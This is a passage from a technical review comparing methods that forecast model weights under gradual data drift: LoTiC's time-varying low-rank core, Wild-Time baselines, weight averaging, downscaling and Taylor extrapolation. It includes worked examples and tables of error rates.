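If B has r columns and A has r rows, the *core* F_t is only r × r. B and A stay the same in every period, and only F_t changes.

This step is exact only if shared matrices of that size exist. Fifteen separate adapters of rank 8 could need up to 120 different columns, and a shared B with eight columns couldn't represent them all. Yao, Cai and colleagues prove that the adapters stay close to a shared set of directions during training, but the proof assumes that training counteracts any movement away from those directions. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether real drift fits into so few directions.

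The core then needs a rule for how it moves. The default is

F_t = e^{tW}

where W is now a trainable r × r matrix, not a pretrained weight matrix. This multiplies the core by the same matrix, e^W, every period. It is the same kind of linear movement that Koodos uses, applied to the core instead of a code for all the weights. W starts at zero, so F_t starts as the identity matrix and LoTiC begins as an ordinary LoRA adapter.

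For a core of rank 2, a suitable choice of W makes e^{tW} a rotation by 18 degrees per period:

W = [ 0, −0.314 ; 0.314, 0 ], where 0.314 is 18 degrees in radians

A core that rotates this way can follow the rotating boundary from the earlier example. Two alternatives to this rule are to generate the core with a recurrent network or to compute it directly from the date.

The pretrained weights never change. Training adjusts B, A and W together on labelled examples from all past periods, using each example's date to calculate F_t. To classify future cases, the developer puts their date into the formula.

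DistilBERT's attention layers contain matrices with 768 rows and 768 columns. For one of these, with r = 8, the parameter counts are:

| Way of adjusting the matrix | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Train the whole matrix | 768 × 768 | 589,824 |
| One LoRA adapter | 8 × (768 + 768) | 12,288 |
| Separate adapters for 15 periods | 15 × 12,288 | 184,320 |
| LoTiC | 12,288 + 8 × 8 | 12,352 |

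In the half-moons experiment by Yao, Cai and colleagues, LoTiC added 64 parameters to the LoRA adapter for each of 18 matrices. This raised the total by 1,152, from 225,026 to 226,178, or about half a percent. The number of parameters added per matrix depends only on the LoRA rank r, so the relative increase gets smaller as the matrices get wider. For LLaMA-3, LoTiC adds 6,144 parameters to 4.7 million, or 0.13%.

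The time saving is smaller. On the half-moons with DistilBERT, LoTiC took 82 seconds to train, less than DRAIN, Koodos or FreKoo but eight times as long as pooled training.

### LoTiC on data with a known rotation

Yao, Cai and colleagues compared LoTiC with eight baselines on six data sets, using pretrained models with 66 million to 8 billion parameters. The baselines were pooled training, last-domain training, incremental fine-tuning, temporal prompts, TEA, and versions of DRAIN, Koodos and FreKoo that forecast the adapter. LoTiC had the best average result in 14 of the 15 combinations of data set and pretrained model.

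In two of the data sets, the half-moons and the digits, the data is rotated 18 degrees further in each period. The methods were trained on 15 periods and predicted the next five. None of the test angles appeared in training, which makes this test harder than either of the half-moons tests in the previous section.

On the half-moons, LoTiC's error was 0.6% with DistilBERT, 2.4% with Qwen3 (0.6 billion parameters) and 0.9% with LLaMA-3. No baseline got below 11%. Koodos fitted the past periods as well as LoTiC and was accurate one step ahead, but its boundary then stopped turning. On the digits, LoTiC roughly halved the error of the best baseline, to 8.6% with the smaller of two pretrained image models and 7.3% with the larger.

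The results on the half-moons don't depend much on the size of the adapter, since the error stayed near 1% for every rank tested between 4 and 512. They may depend on the kind of drift, however, because a rotation at constant speed is the sort of movement that e^{tW} can continue.

### LoTiC on natural data

The other four data sets contain natural drift: the school portraits, news headlines that the models sort by section, arXiv papers that they sort by subject from the title alone, and news stories for which they write the next sentence. DINOv2-B and DINOv2-L are pretrained image models with 86 million and 300 million parameters. The first eight rows show error rates in percent. The last two show ROUGE-L scores, which measure how much the generated sentence overlaps with the real one, so higher is better.

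| Task | Pretrained model | Pooled | Incremental | TEA | LoTiC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits | DINOv2-B | 13.8 | 11.7 | 14.4 | 9.3 |
| Portraits | DINOv2-L | 12.5 | 10.9 | 13.8 | 6.1 |
| Headlines | DistilBERT | 29.2 | 29.1 | 30.1 | 28.4 |
| Headlines | Qwen3 | 30.7 | 31.8 | 29.7 | 27.9 |
| Headlines | LLaMA-3 | 19.3 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 19.0 |
| arXiv papers | DistilBERT | 54.1 | 56.9 | 53.4 | 51.8 |
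| arXiv papers | Qwen3 | 53.2 | 54.5 | 51.1 | 48.4 |
| arXiv papers | LLaMA-3 | 43.5 | 41.8 | 42.8 | 42.6 |
| Next sentence | Qwen3 | 11.4 | 10.7 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| Next sentence | LLaMA-3 | 12.2 | 11.5 | 12.2 | 14.3 |

The portraits show by far the largest drop in error. With DINOv2-L, LoTiC's error is less than half that of pooled training. The best baseline had an error of about 9.8%, roughly four percentage points higher than LoTiC's. The forecasts also cover a long period, since training stops in 1969 and the test runs to 2013.

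On headlines with LLaMA-3, LoTiC lowers the error from 19.3% to 19.0%, a gain about as large as the variation between runs (0.2 to 0.4 points). The training data cover only four years, so LoTiC has just three yearly changes to learn a trend from. On arXiv papers with LLaMA-3, incremental fine-tuning beats LoTiC by 0.8 points, but it isn't a reliable alternative because with DistilBERT and Qwen3 it does worse than pooled training on the same papers.

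On the two text classification tasks, the choice of pretrained model matters much more than the treatment of time. Replacing DistilBERT with LLaMA-3 lowers the error of pooled training by about ten points on both tasks, while LoTiC improves on pooled training with the same model by at most 4.8 points. On the portraits, the treatment of time matters more than the choice of model. Replacing DINOv2-B with DINOv2-L lowers the pooled error by only 1.3 points.

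LLaMA-3 dates from 2024, so, like the pretrained encoders discussed earlier, it has probably seen text from the test years. This could leave less drift for LoTiC to correct, but it can't fully explain the small gains with LLaMA-3, because LoTiC helps Qwen3 more even though Qwen3 is newer.

An ablation on the portraits with DINOv2-B suggests where the gain comes from. Letting B, A or both change over time, without a core, gave errors between 33% and 52%, so sharing B and A is important. The rule for the core also matters, with errors of 9.3% for e^{tW}, 11.5% when the network calculated the core directly from the date, and 12.9% for a recurrent network. Only the first rule clearly beats incremental fine-tuning, which had an error of 11.7%. The comparison doesn't include a core that stops changing at the last training date, which would have measured how much the forecast itself contributes.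 That test would be especially useful for the next-sentence task, where it is less obvious why following a yearly trend should help.

TEA's results show how much such comparisons depend on the set-up. On the portraits, TEA was 7.5 points more accurate than pooled training in Liu and colleagues' tests, but slightly less accurate in Yao, Cai and colleagues' tests. Liu and colleagues trained a small network on portraits up to 1993 and tested it on the next 20 years, whereas Yao, Cai and colleagues adjusted a large pretrained model with data up to 1969 and tested it on the next 44. An average of past experts probably becomes less useful the further ahead it predicts, though the difference in networks could also explain why the results differ.

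## Do forecasting methods beat simple baselines on natural data?

LoTiC's lead was large on data that its developers had rotated themselves, but mostly smaller on natural data, apart from the portraits. Most of the evidence for forecasting comes from researchers testing their own methods. Two groups with no forecasting method of their own have compared ways of coping with natural drift, and both found simple baselines hard to beat.

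### Thirteen methods on six tasks

When Yao and colleagues released the Wild-Time benchmark in 2022, they hoped models could learn from past trends and extrapolate them. They gave the example of a model that estimated flu cases from internet searches. It did very well in 2008 but predicted twice the actual number in 2013.

The benchmark has six tasks. The table shows how well pooled training did on held-out data from the training period and on later data. Scores are accuracies in percent, except for the hospital deaths task, which uses AUC.

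| What the model predicts | Training period | Test period | Score on training period | Score on test period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's sex, from a school portrait | 1930–1969 | 1970–2013 | 98.0 | 79.5 |
| Land use, from a satellite image | 2002–2012 | 2013–2017 | 58.1 | 54.1 |
| Return to hospital within 15 days | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 73.0 | 61.3 |
| Death in hospital | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 90.9 | 72.9 |
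| News section, from a headline | 2012–2015 | 2016–2018 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| Subject of an arXiv paper, from its title | 2007–2016 | 2017–2022 | 53.8 | 45.9 |

The six drops in this table average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the original scores, but the abstract gives an average drop of 20%.

Classifiers in general may lose less than this, because Yao and colleagues included only data sets on which performance fell substantially and gradually. They left out sudden shifts partly because they expected models to extrapolate gradual change more easily. If forecasting works on any natural data, it will probably work on these tasks.

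They compared 13 methods:

- Pooled training.
- Four methods that train on one period after another. These are incremental fine-tuning; EWC and Synaptic Intelligence, which discourage changes to weights that mattered for earlier data; and A-GEM, which keeps some old examples.
- Five methods that look for stable patterns. These are IRM; CORAL; GroupDRO, which concentrates on the period with the highest loss; and mixup and LISA, which train on blends of examples.
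- SimCLR and SwAV, which learn features from images without using the labels.
- Stochastic weight averaging, which averages the weights from several points in one training run.

None of these forecasts anything. The results therefore show how strong the baselines are, not whether forecasting can beat them.

| Task | Pooled | Incremental | Best of the 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits | 79.5 | 82.0 | 84.3 (weight averaging) |
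| Satellite images | 54.1 | 44.3 | 54.1 (pooled) |
| Return to hospital | 61.3 | 62.2 | 66.4 (EWC) |
| Death in hospital | 72.9 | 63.4 | 78.0 (CORAL) |
| Headlines | 70.4 | 69.6 | 71.2 (mixup) |
| arXiv papers | 45.9 | 50.3 | 50.4 (EWC) |

Five different methods have the top scores across the six tasks, and no method beats pooled training on all six. A developer could not have known in advance which one to use. Picking the best of 13 methods after seeing the test scores also exaggerates the gains. In predicting deaths in hospital, CORAL scores five points higher than pooled training, but pooled training's own score varied by about nine points between runs.

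Some of these data sets would be difficult for a forecasting method too. The hospital records give dates only in three-year blocks, to protect patients' privacy. The training data contain two blocks, so a method has only one past change from which to learn a trend. The portraits cover a long period, but accuracy on them doesn't fall steadily. Models trained on portraits from before 1970 did better on portraits from the early 1990s than on ones from the early 1980s.

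### Forecasting from saved weights alone

Madaan and colleagues tested forecasting methods in 2025. They assumed a developer who has only the saved weights from past periods, θ_1 to θ_t, and can't use anything from the future, even to choose settings. They criticise several earlier studies for using future data or for not explaining clearly how they chose their settings.

For their main experiments, they fine-tuned the T5 language model on English news from 2012 to 2016, one month at a time. They used versions with 70 million and 770 million parameters, and tested each month's model on the next 12 months. The tasks were predicting the text of articles and summarising them. They measured *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. On the summaries, a model trained once in January 2012 had a perplexity about 30% higher than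 one updated every month.

They compared the latest model, θ_t, with three ways of adjusting the weights:

- *Averaging* combines all the saved weights, Σ_i α_i θ_i, where the shares α_i are not negative and add up to 1.
- *Downscaling* multiplies the latest weights by a number slightly below 1, which gives αθ_t.
- *Taylor extrapolation* continues the latest change, which gives θ_t + α(θ_t − θ_{t−1}).

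The step size α in the last formula determines whether the method extrapolates. Suppose the bank's weight on income went from 0.8 to 0.7. With α = 1 the forecast is 0.6, and with α = 0 it stays at 0.7. A negative α moves the forecast back towards the earlier weight, so α = −½ gives 0.75, the average of the last two weights.

To choose α without future data, the developer uses older weights to produce candidates for the present with different values of α. She then uses the value that works best on current validation data for the next forecast.

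Madaan and colleagues also tested four of the Wild-Time data sets, using yearly data and mostly smaller networks. They moved the cut-off forward through the data, so the scores are not comparable with those above. The table shows average accuracy on future years.

| Task | Pooled | Latest model | Averaged | Downscaled | Extrapolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits | 92.1 | 92.6 | 87.3 | 92.6 | 81.8 |
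| Headlines | 69.4 | 70.6 | 68.8 | 70.6 | 66.3 |
| arXiv papers | 42.8 | 47.3 | 41.1 | 47.3 | 40.7 |
| Satellite images | 32.8 | 32.3 | 28.6 | 32.3 | 12.5 |

Extrapolation does worst on all four datasets. Its overall score on satellite images is doubtful because it is lower than the average worst-year score the study lists, 14.7%, and a worst-year score can't be higher than the overall average. On the other three, extrapolation scores 4 to 11 points below the latest model, which is a large enough gap to matter.

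The size of these losses is a little surprising, since a step of zero would have returned the latest model. The developer must have chosen steps that worked well on past data and then failed on new data. Madaan and colleagues write that a setting of 1.0 was consistently best on the Wild-Time tasks, but they don't make clear whether they mean the Taylor step or the downscaling factor. If they mean the Taylor step, they repeated the whole of the last change every time.

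Pooled training beats the latest model by half a point on satellite images, and EWC beats it by 0.2 points on portraits, but both leads are about as large as the variation between runs. Madaan and colleagues conclude that no method they tested consistently improved on the latest model.

### What downscaling does

Downscaling came closest to an improvement. On the monthly news tasks, it was the only method that did not make the smaller T5 worse. In a yearly version of the summary task, the latest model had an average perplexity of 7.58 over the next two years, compared with 7.56 for the downscaled model and 9.27 for the extrapolated one. In the second year, downscaling reduced perplexity from 7.66 to 7.59.

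These gains are 1% or less, and on the Wild-Time tasks the downscaled models score almost exactly the same as the latest ones. Madaan and colleagues call the results "sub-par" in one place and consistently better than the baselines in another, but neither description fits the numbers well.

Downscaling uses no information about how the data will change. Madaan and colleagues multiplied the weights of the smaller T5 by 0.957 and those of the larger one by 0.988 in every month. They found that the overall size of the weights kept growing as fine-tuning continued from month to month, and they think this makes the model overconfident. Shrinking the weights may correct some of that overconfidence. A small improvement from downscaling therefore probably comes from better calibration rather than from forecasting next month's model.

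### The same classifier with different weights

One reason that extrapolating a network's weights can fail is that the weights are not unique. Take a small network with one input x and two hidden units:

output = a_1 · ReLU(w_1 x) + a_2 · ReLU(w_2 x)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose nothing changes between year 1 and year 2, but the second training run happens to learn the two units in the opposite order.

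| | w_1 | a_1 | w_2 | a_2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | x |
| Year 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | x |
| Average of the two | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Extrapolation to year 3 | −3 | −3 | 3 | 3 | 9x |

The network computes the same function in both years, so the right forecast is still x. Averaging the weights gives a network that always outputs zero, and extrapolating them gives one whose output is nine times too large. A layer of 100 hidden units has 100! equivalent orderings, a 158-digit number.

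Madaan and colleagues tested weight extrapolation on artificial data in which the correct answer was a weighted sum of the inputs and the true weights followed a smooth cubic curve over time. Linear regression has only one best set of weights, so the fitted weights followed the curve and extrapolating them worked well. A multilayer network trained on the current data predicted just as accurately, but extrapolating its weights worked much worse.

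Starting each month's training from the previous month's weights reduces this problem, and it improved every method tested on news text. In a two-dimensional plot of the T5 weights, models fine-tuned in sequence formed a smooth path, while models fine-tuned separately from the same pretrained model were scattered. But the smooth path was not enough to make extrapolation work. Some of the movement along it may come from the additional training, which makes the weights larger, rather than from changes in the news.

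Extrapolation can work when training itself moves the weights. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to two sets of weights from a single run of reinforcement learning, in which a language model is trained on problems with checkable answers. A moderate step ahead improved the model's score on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems. Larger steps did worse because they magnified errors in the estimated direction. The weights continue towards a fixed goal during such a run, but there is no such goal from one month's news to the next.

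### Whether to stay put or extrapolate

Extrapolation magnifies noise even when the weights are unique. An earlier section compared reusing the last of five noisy estimates with extending a line fitted to all five. Taylor extrapolation with a full step is riskier than extending the fitted line because it uses only the last two estimates.

Suppose a weight moves by v each period, and each estimate of it has an independent error with standard deviation σ. The developer needs the weight h periods ahead. If she reuses the latest estimate, she will be off by hv on average, and the expected squared error is

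h²v² + σ²

If she extends the last two estimates, y_4 and y_5, the forecast is y_5 + h(y_5 − y_4), or (1 + h)y_5 − hy_4. It has no bias as long as the trend continues, but its variance is

[ (1 + h)² + h² ] σ²

This is 5σ² for one period ahead and 61σ² for five. The fitted line's variances were only 1.1σ² and 5.1σ².

The next table includes the cases where the trend stops or reverses right after the last estimate. It gives the expected squared errors as multiples of σ², for v = σ.

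| Forecast | One ahead: continues | One ahead: stops | One ahead: reverses | Five ahead: continues | Five ahead: stops | Five ahead: reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest estimate | 2 | 1 | 2 | 26 | 1 | 26 |
| Fitted line | 1.1 | 2.1 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 30.1 | 105.1 |
| Last two points | 5 | 6 | 9 | 61 | 86 | 161 |

In every column, extending the last two points is less accurate than reusing the last value, even though the trend is as large as the noise. One period ahead, extending the two points beats reusing the last value only if the trend continues and v is more than 2σ. For the fitted line, v only has to exceed about a third of σ.

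When the trend reverses, the true weight moves away from the forecast, so extrapolation doubles the bias from hv to 2hv and quadruples its square. Extrapolation therefore needs a trend that is likely to continue, as well as low noise. Even with no noise, if the trend will either continue or stop, extrapolation has a lower expected squared error than leaving the weight unchanged only when the chance of continuing is above one half. If the trend will either continue or reverse, that chance must be above three quarters.

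A developer can also take a partial step, y_5 + α(y_5 − y_4). Its expected squared error while the trend continues is

(h − α)²v² + (1 + 2α + 2α²)σ²

Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives the best step:

α* = (hv² − σ²) / (v² + 2σ²)

For forecasts one period ahead, α* is always below 1. It is ½ when v is 2σ, zero when v equals σ, and −⅓ when v is half of σ. With no trend it is −½, which amounts to averaging the last two estimates to reduce noise.

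This helps explain a striking result from Madaan and colleagues. To find out why extrapolation failed on news summaries, they made an exception to their own rule and chose α using validation data from the future. The best value changed from month to month and was often below 1 or negative. They correctly conclude that interpolation is sometimes preferable. But the formula can give values below 1 or negative even when the trend is perfectly steady, if the noise is large enough. The result therefore shows that the difference between two sets of weights is a poor guide to the trend in the news, not that there is no trend.

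The formula fits the experiments only roughly. Weights fine-tuned in sequence share some of their errors, and a small error in one weight can matter much more than an error of the same size in another.

Their Taylor method also uses the same weights for all 12 future months, although a steady trend would move them further each month. So they tried learning a single typical change from the whole history of weights and letting its size depend on how far ahead the model had to predict. This is closer to fitting a line, but it still did worse than the latest model, so neither noise in the last two points nor a fixed step can fully explain the failure.

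### The older forecasting methods on larger data

Madaan and colleagues did not run gradient interpolation, DRAIN or Koodos, which they considered impractical because gradient interpolation requires changes to the network and the other two need an extra network that grows with the number of weights. They also argue that ten yearly models are far too few to learn a complicated path through millions of dimensions.

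Liu and colleagues, who developed the expert-averaging method TEA, ran several of these methods on larger data sets. Their table also includes DiWA, which averages the weights of several networks without using dates. The scores below are average accuracies on future periods.

| Data set | Pooled | DiWA (no dates) | Gradient interpolation | LSSAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits | 88.5 | 95.4 | 96.4 | 92.1 |
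| Rotated digits | 92.1 | 92.1 | 91.0 | 90.4 |
| Satellite images | 59.8 | 60.8 | 50.8 | 48.7 |
| CLEAR-10 photographs | 81.2 | 81.2 | 71.3 | 55.7 |
| CLEAR-100 photographs | 63.2 | 64.7 | 51.1 | 39.4 |
| Headlines | 71.5 | 71.5 | 66.3 | – |
| arXiv papers | 52.4 | 52.8 | 49.2 | – |

Gradient interpolation does best on portraits, ahead of even TEA, but worse than pooled training on every other data set. The comparison is unfair to it on the last five data sets, because Liu and colleagues applied it only to the final layer and left out its fine-tuning stage, which would have taken 400 GPU hours per pass over the data. They did run LSSAE in full on all the image data, but it beat pooled training only on portraits.

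The two CLEAR collections are a poor test of forecasting because the accuracy of pooled training hardly falls on them over time. On CLEAR-10, it was 80.8% in the first future period and 81.2% over all five. LSSAE's low scores are therefore probably due to weakness at classifying large photographs rather than poor forecasting.

The portraits are also a poor test, because pooled training does unusually badly on them in this set-up and nearly any change helps. Even IRM, which ignores the order of the periods, gained six points, and SWAD, which like DiWA averages weights without using dates, reached 95.0%. Gradient interpolation beat pooled training by eight points but DiWA by only one.

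TEA's advantage over pooled training also doesn't look much like the effect of following a trend. Following a correct trend should help more in later periods, because the pooled model gets further out of date. But averaged over the seven data sets, TEA led by 3.0 points in the first future period and by 3.1 points over all future periods. The lead did grow on the rotated digits, where the trend is known to continue, and somewhat on the arXiv papers.

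In a second comparison, Liu and colleagues tested methods that receive data one period at a time. Incremental fine-tuning averaged 71.1% over the seven data sets, compared with 71.8% for EvoS, 70.6% for DRAIN and 70.1% for W-Diff. However, DRAIN could adjust only the final layer on the five larger data sets. W-Diff, which predicts the final layer's weights, took about 80 times as long to train as incremental fine-tuning. On both CLEAR collections, SimCLR beat every forecasting method, including TEA.

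*Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization*, which presents LoTiC, reports results for versions of DRAIN, Koodos and FreKoo that forecast a LoRA adapter. On rotated digits with the smaller image model, pooled training had an error of 20.0%, while FreKoo had 28.7% and DRAIN and Koodos had over 61%. All three methods had easily beaten pooled training on rotated digits when they forecast the weights of small networks.

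Both sets of results come from researchers who were comparing their own method with older ones, so they had less reason to get the best performance from the older methods. Still, the results are consistent with Madaan and colleagues' view that methods that work on small networks don't necessarily work on large ones.

### Why the studies disagree

The largest reported gains come from settings where extrapolation is most likely to work. In the rotating data, the trend is certain to continue. Most forecasting methods also did well on the five natural data sets in Yu and colleagues' comparison, but each has only one test period, one step ahead. The trend may have continued by chance in that period, and a single period can't show how often it would continue.

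The choice of what to extrapolate matters too. The weights of a LoRA adapter have the same problem as the weights of the small network above, because different matrices B and A can have the same product. Suppose B and A are single numbers, with B = 2 and A = 3 in one year and B = 3 and A = 2 in the next. The correction BA is 6 in both years, but extrapolating B and A separately gives B = 4 and A = 1 for the third year, so the forecast correction is 4.

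LoTiC avoids this because its B and A stay fixed over time. If they have full rank, two different cores can't produce the same correction. This answers the objection about non-unique weights, and the core's small size answers the one about computing resources, but neither property makes the future more likely to follow the trend.

The studies also differ in what data they allow for training. LoTiC and TEA both train on all the past data, which the developer in Madaan and colleagues' setup can't do. This probably explains why averaging weights helped in TEA but hurt in Madaan and colleagues' study, where the averaged models were between 2 and 6 points less accurate than the latest ones. TEA's experts share a base model trained on every period, whereas Madaan and colleagues' average includes early models that weren't trained on the later periods.

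Tuning on future data can't easily explain LoTiC's results. Its developers chose the settings with validation data from past periods and always used the final version of the model, not the training pass that did best on the test years. But they don't explain how they chose their default rule for how the core moves, which clearly beat the two alternatives on the portraits. The paper describes which kind of drift each rule suits, but a developer would have to recognise that drift before seeing any future data.

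Differences in set-up can be as large as the differences between methods. The table shows accuracy on the portraits in four studies.

| Set-up | Pooled | Incremental | Best forecasting method tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, trained to 1969, tested on 1970–2013 | 79.5 | 82.0 | None |
| Small network, retrained every year, tested on the next 10 years | 92.1 | 92.6 | 81.8 (Taylor) |
| Small network, trained to 1993, tested on the next 20 years | 88.5 | 94.7 | 96.4 (gradient interpolation) |
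| Large pretrained network, trained to 1969, tested on 1970–2013 | 87.5 | 89.1 | 93.9 (LoTiC) |

The rows come from Yao and colleagues, Madaan and colleagues, Liu and colleagues and *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization*, in that order. Pooled training varies by almost 13 points, more than any forecasting method gains over it. In the third row, incremental fine-tuning provides most of the gain. LoTiC's lead of nearly five points over incremental fine-tuning is the strongest result for forecasting here, and it comes from one of the hardest set-ups, with forecasts up to 44 years ahead. A wrong trend does more harm over longer horizons, as the calculation above shows, but there is also more to gain from a correct one.

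Madaan and colleagues' negative result covers averaging, downscaling and simple straight-line extrapolation of a network's weights. They have not tested LoTiC, TEA, FreKoo or the methods that forecast features. The LoTiC paper doesn't cite their study or include downscaling among its baselines, though it does include incremental fine-tuning, which is how Madaan and colleagues trained their latest model.

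The two studies' tests are most alike on news text, where both use English articles from WMT, a collection made for a machine-translation conference. Madaan and colleagues divided the articles from 2012 to 2016 by month and found that extrapolation made the model worse at predicting text. The LoTiC study divided the articles from 2012 to 2021 by year, trained on the first six years and had the model write the next sentence of a story. LoTiC scored 14% to 16% higher than the best baseline.

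That score was ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the real sentence. Madaan and colleagues warn against relying on it for this purpose because it reflects word choice more than meaning and often disagrees with human judges. A model could raise its ROUGE-L score by matching the style of news articles better, without capturing anything about how the news had changed. Comparing the perplexity of LoTiC with that of the fixed-core version suggested earlier would help separate the two explanations.
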